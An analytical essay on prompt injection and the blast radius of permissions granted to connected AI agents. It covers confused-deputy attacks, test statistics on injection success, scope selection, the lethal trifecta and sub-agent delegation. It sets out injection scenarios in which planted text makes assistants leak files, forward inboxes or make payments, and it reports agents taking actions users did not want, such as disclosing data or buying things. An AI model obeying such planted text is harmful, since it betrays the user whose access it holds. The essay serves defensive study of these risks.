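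Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply, and giving the compiler only the file's name would not let it write there. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, so he had a commercial interest in this remedy, but his account of what went wrong is convincing even to someone who prefers a different remedy.

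### From the compiler to Ana's assistant

The parts of the story correspond closely to those of a connected agent. The table uses the earlier example in which a client's document contains an instruction for Ana's assistant to read a salary file.

| Tymshare | Ana's firm |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The home files license | The access token for Ana's drive |
| The customer | The client who planted the instruction |
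| The name `(SYSX)BILL` | The name `Salaries 2026` |
| The operating system | Google's Drive server |

The agent's case is worse than the compiler's in two ways. Hardy's customer had an account at Tymshare, ran the compiler himself and typed the name where the compiler expected a file name. The client has no access to Ana's assistant and only has to write a document that it will read.

The compiler also had separate code for its two jobs, so once the new system call existed, a programmer could mark one piece as acting for the customer and the other as acting under the license. An agent has no such division, because a single model chooses every call after reading Ana's request and the client's document together. Even if the Drive server let the assistant request a file "on the client's authority", the model would still have to recognise that the client's text had prompted the call, and that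 text could mislead it about what prompted the call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorization and not only as a weakness of the model. It arranges the parties in layers, with the user at the top and the tools at the bottom. In an injection, the agent uses the user's authority to act on text that arrived through a tool. The paper recommends keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and of where each piece of information came from. Ana's mailbox appears in both, since she authorises the assistant to read it and strangers write much of what it contains. An ordinary access check uses only the first record. The paper recommends checking every tool call against both, so that a stranger's email can't authorise a call that Ana's token would allow.

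This view of the problem is useful because it gives developers something to do besides wait for a model that never makes mistakes. However, the paper is a review of 89 sources and doesn't test the design it proposes. The second record is also hard to keep, because a program can log which email the model read but can't easily determine whether that email or Ana's request led to a particular call.

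### The argument

The case against giving a connected agent broad access has four premises:

1. The agent's calls succeed because of the connection, whatever prompted them.
2. Outsiders can put text where the agent reads it.
3. Such text sometimes changes which calls the agent makes.
4. Nothing between the call and the resource checks whose purpose the call serves.

An outsider can therefore sometimes make the agent read, change or send anything its grant allows.

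The word "anything" goes slightly further than the premises, which would all be true even if planted text could make an agent run a search but never send an email. The full conclusion requires the third premise to hold for every kind of call the agent can make, and nobody has shown that. But in tests, the danger isn't limited to harmless calls. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, uses planted text to try to cause data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. Some of these attacks succeed even against recent models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. A more careful conclusion is that we can't safely rule out any call the agent can make, which is enough for someone deciding what to connect.

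### The user's own permissions

One possible objection to the first premise is that Ana's assistant can do only what Ana herself can do. It can't open a file that she can't open, so connecting it creates no new power.

This is true, and it does limit the damage, since an agent connected to a nearly empty account can't reveal much. But Ana was always able to email the salary file to a client. The file was safe because she didn't want to. Before she connected the assistant, the client couldn't get the file without deceiving Ana or one of her staff, or breaking into an account. Now he may be able to get it by writing a sentence in a document, although nobody has changed his permissions or hers. In Miller's terms, he has gained authority without gaining permission. Hardy's compiler also stayed within its permissions, since its license covered the billing file.

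### Limiting the agent to trusted text

Users have the most control over the second premise. If an assistant reads only a price list that Ana wrote herself, outsiders cannot plant anything in what it reads, and the argument does not apply to that assistant.

But much of the work people want from agents is reading what other people wrote. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in which people attacked agents with planted text. They list emails, documents and code repositories among the outside material that agents now handle. Ana's firm translates clients' documents, so an assistant that couldn't open them would be of little use to her.

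Ana could restrict the assistant to messages from senders she knows. That would keep out much of the injected text, but people she knows also pass on text from strangers. A translator may forward a client's instructions or paste part of a web page into the chat. An attacker may take over a colleague's email account.

Other people's agents could also spread planted text. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes texts that made OpenAI's agents pursue an attacker's goal and copy the attack into their email replies, files and Slack posts. OpenAI's testers found these texts in simulated environments. If such texts worked in real accounts, an honest colleague's agent could send Ana's assistant an attacker's instructions.

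The second premise is therefore true of only some connections. Ana can make it false for a folder of her own files, but she can hardly do so for a mailbox that anyone can send email to.

### How often current models follow planted text

The objection to the third premise has become much stronger during 2026, because newer models follow planted instructions far less often.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system trained to attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79%, which cut the failure rate from about one in 27 to about one in 480. These figures count attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the earlier model. OpenAI also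 uses GPT-Red to train its models, so they may do better against it than against an unfamiliar attacker.

Gray Swan's outside test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. At least one attack on Astra succeeded within fifteen attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, two versions before its current model, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

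OpenAI's Dots did better still. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red could revise an email based on the dot's replies and tool calls, but all 2,638 attempts failed. Human testers had a little more success, and OpenAI changed the Dots' instructions in response to some of their findings. OpenAI says the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several services.

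Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes a similar result outside a laboratory. People sent emails to a test copy of the assistant OpenClaw to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and its instructions prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of an email. Nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts.

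If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 16,600 emails, that is about one in 5,500. This limit applies only to attacks like those tested, so a new technique could succeed much more often.

Training also doesn't remove the original cause, which is that models only weakly separate instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse" and lists it as the main mechanism behind both indirect injection and jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

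The third premise therefore still holds, since it requires only that injections sometimes succeed, but they succeed much less often than they did a year ago. For a low-stakes task, the remaining risk may well be acceptable. Willison agrees that the AI labs' training seems to work, but still wouldn't recommend using an agent for real work where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### What a score of 97.13% means

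GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than Astra and scores lower. Cross reports 97.13% for Sol on indirect injection, and 95.80% for the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna. He took both figures from an analysis of OpenAI's system card on a blog called CellCog. OpenAI published the results as a chart in an appendix that it added to the Astra card on 22 September 2026.

OpenAI labels the measure "defender success rate averaged per defender query". The defender is the model under attack, and a query most naturally means one attempt to mislead it. On that reading, the score is the average share of attempts that fail, not the share of users who are safe or of attackers who give up without succeeding.

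On this reading, an average attempt against GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.9713ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9713ⁿ. For 100 attempts, this is about 95%. The table gives the same calculation for Astra.

| Attempts | GPT-6 Sol (97.13%) | GPT-6 Astra (99.79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 2% |
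| 100 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% |

Small differences near 100% matter a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying, since sending another email takes almost no effort. But the percentages in the table assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful.

An average can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks always work in 2.87% of scenarios and never work in the rest. The model would score 97.13%, but an attacker who tried one scenario a hundred times would have a 2.87% chance of success, instead of the 95% expected if attempts were independent. Real models are somewhere in between. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of success after twenty. The measured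 rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone who repeats similar attacks on the same agent should therefore expect less success than if the attempts were independent.

A more skilled attacker can do better than the average. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The test used OpenAI's internal copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A score against one attacker is of little use for predicting the score against another, although few outsiders will have GPT-Red's advantages, such as seeing which tools the agent called.

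Attempts can also affect one another. The 6,000 emails in Willison's example led Google to suspend an account, and the Dots often reported suspicious messages to the user, so a real attacker might be discovered long before the hundredth email.

Instead of making repeated, less productive attempts on Ana, an attacker can send one email to each of 100,000 people. Many of their agents will run on the same model, so a text that misleads one has a good chance of misleading others. These shared failures could make a single successful text much more damaging across all users.

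### Approvals and policies

The fourth premise is too strong because some products check calls. Google's servers can prompt the user to approve sensitive actions, and OpenAI has a separate model that reviews certain commands and can block them.

Other safeguards look like checks between the call and the resource but depend on the model's own judgement. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, is a set of instructions to the model about when to request the user's approval. In OpenAI's tests with workplace software, agents sometimes took actions the user hadn't wanted, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised purchase. The policy reduced the rate of these actions from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The policy is worth having, especially for the weaker model.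 But if planted text has convinced a model that the user wants a file sent, the same model may also conclude that it doesn't need approval.

Surapani and colleagues look for three properties in an agent system: each important action can be traced to a person's authority, stays within what that person delegated, and can be contested afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably have all three. A more accurate fourth premise is that usually nothing outside the model checks whose purpose a call serves. The outsider can then cause only the actions that existing checks allow, which in Ana's case probably still include reading any of her own files.

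### One file and the right to send mail

Suppose Ana disconnects the drive and the mailbox. A client has sent her a confidential agreement to translate, and she drags it into the chat. The assistant now has a capability to this one file and the right to send email so it can deliver the translation. It has no ambient authority over her other files.

One annex to the agreement comes from another company and contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the full document to a certain address for a "terminology check". If Ana's assistant follows the instruction, it sends the agreement to a stranger, using only the file and the permission she gave it.

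Hardy's remedy works for the compiler because the customer has to supply a capability for the file he wants to overwrite, and he has none for the billing records. Whoever wrote the annex doesn't have to supply a capability, because the assistant already has the file and the right to send it. The planted line only influences how the assistant uses them. Rajani and colleagues identified this gap in Hardy's remedy.

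Ana could also limit the assistant to emailing only her client. It then couldn't send anything to the address in the annex. But the text it reads could still mislead it into sending the client something it shouldn't, such as the translator's private comments on the draft.

If the assistant can access only the agreement but can email anyone, the planted line can make it leak that one confidential document. The assistant is equally easy to mislead when Ana's whole drive is connected, but an attacker could then use the line to steal any of 12,000 files.

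## How to define and measure the blast radius

The reach of a grant is everything it allows its holder to read, change or send. The blast radius is the part of that reach that an attacker can use after misleading the agent. For example, an attacker who misleads Ana's assistant may not get all 12,000 of her files, because the assistant might stop after a few or Ana might refuse to approve the email that would send them out.

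### A formula for reach

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines the reach of a grant by the operations its scopes allow. If F is a grant and M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows, the reach is:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

The symbol ⋃ means a union, which contains everything in any of the sets, with duplicates counted once. If one scope allows searching and reading and another allows reading and editing, a grant of both has a reach of three operations.

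Xu also calls A(F) "the blast radius of holding F". Others use the term similarly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in AI agents, describes methods that use a map of permissions to count every resource a program can access. But on this definition, an agent that needs approval for every email has the same blast radius as one that needs none, if their grants are the same.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the blast radius more narrowly, as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. Under this definition, the blast radius ends at an approval prompt. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget. If Ana's salary file scored 0.5 and her assistant had 0.2 left in its budget, the assistant couldn't open the file even though its permissions covered it. *Data Agents Under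 Attack* (2026) tests attacks on six data-analysis systems and uses a five-level scale to measure how far an attack's unauthorized effects actually spread.

Reach is the safer measure for deciding what to connect, because it doesn't require guessing how an attack will go. Blast radius is more useful for judging approvals and other checks, which can limit an attacker without changing the access the agent has been granted.

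A(F) also counts kinds of operation, not files, so the scope `drive.readonly` has the same A(F) whether the drive holds three files or 12,000. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) similarly criticises OAuth scopes because they may, for example, allow payments without limiting how much the agent can pay for the user's task.

Counting operations can be misleading. The scope `drive.file` allows creating, editing and reading, while `drive.readonly` allows only reading. But `drive.file` grants access file by file, so it is much safer for Ana if she is mainly worried about theft. A fuller measure would count each operation together with each item it can apply to.

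### Ana's expected exposure

Suppose Ana's assistant reads a hostile document while summarising her three contracts. Leaving aside her calendar and chat, the assistant can read 12,000 files and 40,000 messages, 52,000 items in total. Assume the document has a 1% chance of misleading the assistant and that a successful attack exposes all of them. The expected exposure, the average over many such documents, is then 0.01 × 52,000 = 520 items. If the assistant could read only the three contracts, the expected exposure would be 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 items.

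The table shows what happens if Ana changes the model, the grant or both.

| Chance of success | Items within reach | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52,000 | 520 |
| 0.1% | 52,000 | 52 |
| 1% | 5,200 | 52 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.003 |

Making the model ten times as resistant to injection reduces the exposure exactly as much as cutting the grant's reach to a tenth. But Ana has much more room to cut the reach, which is over 17,000 times what the task needs. With both accounts fully connected, the injection success rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 1.7 million to bring the exposure down to 0.03.

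A tenfold improvement in resistance is realistic. In Anthropic's September 2026 safety report, single attempts on Gray Swan's injection benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 0.6% against Fable 5. With up to fifteen attempts, the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose to 1.0%, the same rate assumed in Ana's example. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

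As in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the success rate depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger attacking system on 40 coding scenarios and then tested it on the same scenarios, which is practice few real attackers could get. Anthropic reports that the system succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, or 13% with software that scans for injections. All the successes without the scanning software were against an older model that takes over when Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request. This distinction matters little to users, because they get the older model's answers in those cases.

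Ana can count what her assistant has access to, even though she can't know how skilled her attackers will be. At a 57% success rate, her expected exposure would be about 29,600 items with both accounts connected and 1.7 with three files. With three files, her exposure can never exceed three items. She could also disconnect the mailbox while she works on the contracts, which would cut the original figure from 520 to 120 without any change to the drive.

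However, access that is too narrow can make an assistant's work worse. If one of the three contracts refers to an annex in another file, an assistant that can open only the contracts can't read the annex and may write a worse summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a review of a year of agent deployments, which found that agents with overly narrow permissions worked from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. So the smallest grant that lets an agent finish a task isn't always the best one.

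### What the average leaves out

Under the assumptions above, one hostile document in a hundred exposes everything and the rest expose nothing, so Ana will never lose exactly 520 items. A translation firm could probably cope with a leak of 520 routine messages but might not survive a leak of every client's confidential documents.

The average also doesn't show whether many firms are harmed at once. Suppose 1,000 firms like Ana's receive the same hostile document, and each has a 1% chance of losing everything. On average, ten firms lose everything. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be fairly close to ten. But if all the firms use the same model and the document misleads either every copy or none, there is a 99% chance that no firm loses anything and a 1% chance that all 1,000 lose everything. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue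 that this is why no number of agents can diversify away the risk from a shared model.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt a formula that banks use to estimate loan losses. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the money it would lose and by the amount at stake. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the blast radius. Ana's calculation is a simple version in which every item has the same severity.

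A salary file matters far more than a newsletter, and an attacker can exploit this because the agent can search. Suppose Ana always notices something wrong after her assistant has sent out twenty files. The attacker then gets at most twenty files, but the planted text can tell the assistant to look for salaries and bank details first. If the assistant could reach only a random tenth of the items, or 5,200, the attacker could still steal twenty, but any particular sensitive file would have a 90% chance of being out of reach.

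The count of 52,000 also covers only what the assistant can read. If Ana let it delete her files as well, the expected exposure would still be 520. Nagaraj and Lee include the chance of repairing the damage in their measure of severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then reversing it. If Ana had an 80% chance of noticing a deletion in time and a 90% chance of then restoring the files, ψ would be 0.72, and 28% of the harm would remain on average. For a stolen file, ψ is close to zero, because she can't undo the disclosure. Backups help with deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the primary data and the recovery data.

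Multiplying averages can also understate the expected exposure. Suppose half of Ana's requests are specific, with a 0.2% chance of a successful attack and 1,000 items at risk. The other half are open-ended, with a 1.8% chance and 51,000 items at risk. Multiplying the average chance (1%) by the average number of items (26,000) gives an exposure of 260 items. The correct figure is 460, because attacks succeed more often when more is at risk. Nagaraj and Lee expect this to be common, since a single attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them and extend the agent's access. In their worked example, the expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages, and the worst episode in a thousand is at least 210 times as bad as the average one. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

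Finally, Ana's calculation covers one document. With fifty hostile documents in a year, and an independent 1% chance for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%, by the same formula as for repeated attempts on GPT-6 Sol. Her expected exposure is then about 20,500 different items with both accounts connected, or 1.2 with three files. (Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to the steps an agent takes, and write that the chance rises faster than the number of steps when the chance per step is small. In fact, doubling the steps always less than doubles the chance.)

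### Grants with no single smallest choice

Least privilege seems to require only that Ana choose the smallest grant that is enough for the task. Xu checked whether a smallest grant always exists, using Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions that allow each operation. Google's table covers 23,852 operations across 517 programming interfaces. Microsoft's covers Graph, the interface to its workplace services, and has 22,305 entries that link endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) to 919 permissions.

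Xu treats one grant as smaller than another only if the larger one allows everything the smaller one does and more. A grant is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller grant is sufficient. Two grants can both be minimal if each allows something the other doesn't, because then neither is smaller.

Since there is no public record of how often agents perform each task, Xu generated tasks from the tables. A typical Google task includes all the operations on one kind of resource, while a Microsoft task includes a group of closely related endpoints.

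| Kind of task | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, for an application acting as itself | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, operations on one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of operations | 25,020 | 3.4% to 4.0% |

Xu attributes Google's lower figures to its finer scopes. The percentages describe the two companies' tables, so an agent that mostly reads email may run into the problem more or less often. The tables also don't show which files or messages a permission covers. Xu argues that adding this detail could only increase the number of grants that can't be ranked, as the two Drive scopes suggest.

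One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, the company's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal for it. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 operations across 10 services, and `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 across 27. But Xu classifies 144 of the `bigquery` operations as changing something, compared with 61 for the other scope. (The classification relies mainly on the type of web request, which may be why a read-only scope has any.) So `bigquery` is probably the better choice for someone worried about theft, but the worse one for someone worried about sabotage.

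Xu compared grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. Two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs that couldn't be ranked by containment. For Microsoft, the figure was 23.4% for work accounts and 15.7% for applications.

Microsoft also rates nearly all its permissions on a scale from 1 to 4, but it often gives the same rating to a broad permission and a narrower one that allows the same task. For example, an application can list and create permission grants with either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4.

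This rating may be justified, because even with only 11 endpoints, a permission that lets a program create permission grants is dangerous. The program may be able to give itself or others more access. But an administrator who looks only at the rating wouldn't learn that the other permission reaches over thirty times as many endpoints.

The scale is also coarse in general. It gives equal ratings to 67.4% of unrankable pairs for work accounts and 74.4% for applications, compared with about 61% of pairs in which one grant is smaller. Most ties therefore have little to do with grants being unrankable.

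The choice of grant can greatly change how many operations are within reach. Editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel requires either a grant that reaches 6 operations or one that reaches 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's service for app developers, the options reach 248 or 12,247. The typical difference is smaller. Counting each set of competing grants once, Xu finds that the median ratio between the widest and narrowest minimal grants is 2.0 for Google, 3.1 for Microsoft applications and 3.6 for Microsoft work accounts.

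### Which grants models choose

An agent may have to choose its own permissions, so Xu tested six leading models from six companies. In 1,176 decisions, a model saw a task and only the minimal grants for it. When the models saw just the permissions' names, they chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations each grant allows, they chose the narrowest grant 79.9% of the time. With the counts shown, three models chose it in at least 95.9% of decisions, and the other three in 53.1% to 76.5%.

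In another 1,708 decisions, Xu mixed in larger grants and told the models to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, which would give them nearly perfect scores on existing tests of whether agents take more privilege than they need. But they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time, and one that was smallest on all four measures 66.7% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so the model's choice is harder to defend as a reasonable preference for one kind of risk over another.

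The test gave the models a short list of sufficient grants, whereas a real agent has to think of the permissions itself and may request too little or invent a scope. It therefore doesn't show how often agents request too much in practice. But adding one number improved the models' choices, which suggests that showing the reach of each option to whoever chooses would be an easy improvement. Xu recommends that services show the alternatives to the person approving a grant. This would also help Ana, who can't tell from the name `drive.readonly` that it covers 12,000 files.

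### Who has to take part

Two agents can have the same reach but need different amounts of help to use it. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. A participant might be the AI assistant, the user who approves its requests, or another AI model that reviews them. They did this for 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

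Codex has a mode that asks the user for approval, one that asks a reviewing model, and one called Full Access. In either approval mode, 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible. Full Access makes all 599 possible, so it barely increases what the system can do. But it lets the assistant achieve all of them alone. In the approval modes, the assistant can achieve only 318 (53%) alone, and the other 279 possible outcomes also need the reviewer.

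Full Access allows 0.3% more possible outcomes. But an attacker who has misled only the assistant can bring about nearly twice as many outcomes as before, which is the more relevant comparison for prompt injection.

Gemini CLI shows the same pattern. Its three ordinary modes allow the same 552 outcomes, but the default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 of them, another for 382, and Yolo mode for only seven. Turning on review by another AI model involves that model in almost every outcome but doesn't make any of them impossible.

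A second reviewer is useful only if it sometimes rejects a request. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer equally, however careful or independent it is, and note that people accept most permission prompts. If an AI reviewer reads the same planted text as the assistant, the text might mislead both.

Extra agents don't necessarily add a check either. In Codex, the assistant can start further assistants that inherit its permissions, and each can achieve as much alone as the original. OpenCode's helper agent Explore is meant for looking through code, but it can achieve all 537 outcomes possible in OpenCode's normal mode. An attacker therefore has more agents to mislead, and each can act without another agent's approval.

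The names of the modes can also be misleading. OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode, which a user might expect to keep the agent from changing anything. Gemini CLI's version removes the ability to run commands, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. OpenCode's version blocks the usual file-editing tool but still lets the agent run commands, which can also change files. The same 537 outcomes are possible as in normal mode, and a single participant can still achieve each of them, so by this measure OpenCode's Plan mode does not limit the damage from an injection.

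These results apply to particular versions of the products and show what is possible, not how likely it is. Chen and colleagues also give every outcome equal weight and may have missed ways of achieving some of them. They studied coding agents, but their question applies to Ana's accounts too. Her assistant can probably read the salary file without her approval, but may need it to email the file to a client. If every way of sending out her data needed her approval, and she refused nine theft attempts in ten, her expected exposure would fall from 520 items to 52, even though the assistant could still read all 52,000. A model ten times as resistant to prompt injection would achieve the same reduction.

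## How several connections combine

The total of 52,000 items is the number in Ana's drive plus the number in her mailbox. It doesn't reflect the assistant's ability to move data from one to the other, which neither connection allows by itself.

Suppose the assistant can only read the drive, and a client's document contains an instruction to send him `Salaries 2026`. The assistant may open the file but cannot send it, so at worst the salaries appear in an answer that only Ana reads. Now suppose the assistant has no access to the drive but can use a new, empty mailbox. A hostile message could make it send junk mail in Ana's name, but it has no private data to leak. With both connections, a hostile message could make it find the salary file and paste the contents into a reply. Each server would receive only an ordinary request. The formula for reach counts both operations but doesn't account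 for the assistant's ability to pass data from one to the other.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 kinds of threat to systems built on MCP, including attacks that combine several connections, under the name "connector chaining". *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides the attack into three stages: taking in the attacker's text, collecting private data and disclosing it. A different company may have written the tools for each stage, so separate security reviews could approve every tool.

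The same route can leak data without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that even a cooperative agent can carry a sensitive value from one tool to another. Shane Mac's bot did this with his bank balances.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule for judging a set of connections comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outward, so Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely. He writes that companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the channel through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

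A single connection can complete the trifecta. Anyone can email Ana, her mailbox contains private messages, and her assistant can send mail from it. Disconnecting the drive therefore wouldn't make her assistant safe, although it would limit what an attacker could steal to her 40,000 messages. Willison gives another example, the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server can read public comments written by anyone, read private code and publish proposed changes.

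### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties, A, B and C, within one session. A new session starts with none of the previous session's text in the model's input.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | A: untrustworthy inputs |
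| Access | Private data | B: private data or sensitive systems |
| Action | Communicating outward | C: communicating outward or changing something |
| Main concern | Data theft | Data theft and harmful actions |
| Applies to | A combination of tools | One session |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

Meta applies the rule to Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives a spam email with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The bot could remove A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by working somewhere with no private data, such as a test environment. It could restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Ana would probably restrict C, because she needs the assistant to read clients' mail.

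An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access but no private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. This switch has to be one-way. If Ana's assistant looked up legal terms online, read her contracts and then went back online, any instruction from the first web page would still be in its input and could make it send the contracts out.

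Neither rule measures how much an attacker could take. Both treat an assistant that can read three confidential files the same as one that can read 12,000, because each has access to private data. Meta therefore describes its rule as supplementing least privilege, not replacing it.

Both rules are also hard to follow. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that the abilities people want from agents tend to require all three properties, and that pilot projects fail when the restrictions are too tight. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive. Personal agents like Dots do much of their work in the background.

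### Harm without an exit channel

The trifecta covers only data theft. If Ana's assistant can delete files, a hostile message can make it destroy her records without sending anything to anyone.

Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* gives two more examples, both about an agent that processes insurance claims. In the first, hidden text in a claim tells the agent to approve it and pay €4,800 into the attacker's account. In the second, the text tells the agent to look up every earlier claim, one at a time, and retry after each failure. The lookup service charges for each request and eventually blocks the insurer, delaying legitimate claims. Blue41 sells monitoring for agents, so it benefits from finding dangers that simple rules miss, but the examples are sound.

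The Rule of Two does better on the first example, because a payment system is sensitive and a payment changes something. It may miss the second, because looking up a record changes nothing unless the resulting charge counts as a change.

Willison welcomed Meta's inclusion of harmful changes among the risks, but objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B also includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can't change anything that matters. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

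Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but somebody now has to decide which systems are sensitive. Ana might not consider her calendar sensitive until a planted message makes the assistant cancel a week of client meetings.

### Counting the routes

An agent that can both read and write in each of k services can move data between any two of them by reading from one and writing to the other. Each of the k sources has k − 1 possible destinations, so there are k(k − 1) directed routes. Ana's drive, mailbox, calendar and chat have 4 × 3 = 12 routes between them, and ten services would have 10 × 9 = 90.

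When an assistant already has k services, connecting another adds 2k routes, one in each direction between the new service and each existing one. A fifth connection would therefore give Ana's assistant eight more routes, although the consent screen would describe only the new service.

The formula gives an upper bound because the agent may not be able to both read and write through every connection. If Ana made the drive read-only, the agent could not move anything into it, and nine of the twelve routes would remain.

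Many of the remaining routes are also useless to a thief, who needs one that starts at valuable data and ends at an exit channel. Suppose outsiders can read only the emails and calendar invitations that the assistant sends. If the assistant can write to all four services, three of the twelve routes end in the mailbox and three in the calendar, so six can carry data to a stranger.

The six routes into the drive and the chat can still spread planted instructions. A hostile email might make the assistant save a note in the drive. If Ana later limits the assistant to her own files, it may treat the note as one of them. McKerchar describes the same problem with an agent's memory, where a planted entry can mislead the agent in every later session. Any rule applied to one session at a time has this weakness, because the untrusted text may have arrived in an earlier one.

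The formula also leaves out routes within a single service. The assistant can read a private message in Ana's mailbox and forward it from the same mailbox, and this may be the most dangerous route.

### Sub-agents

An assistant may divide a task among sub-agents, which often inherit its connections, as they do in Codex. Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent may get only part of the user's request and then call tools with a credential that doesn't identify the user. They argue that a sub-agent whose job is to summarise shouldn't inherit permission to write.

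*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into an exact rule. Each grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and a depth that limits further delegation. A sub-agent's grant can't exceed its parent's in any of these, and its depth must be smaller. For example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may start a formatter that can only rework text and return it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses the delegation.

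This prevents authority from growing as it passes down the chain. But the parent can still pass on all of its authority with the depth reduced by one, so something else has to limit the grant to what the smaller job needs.

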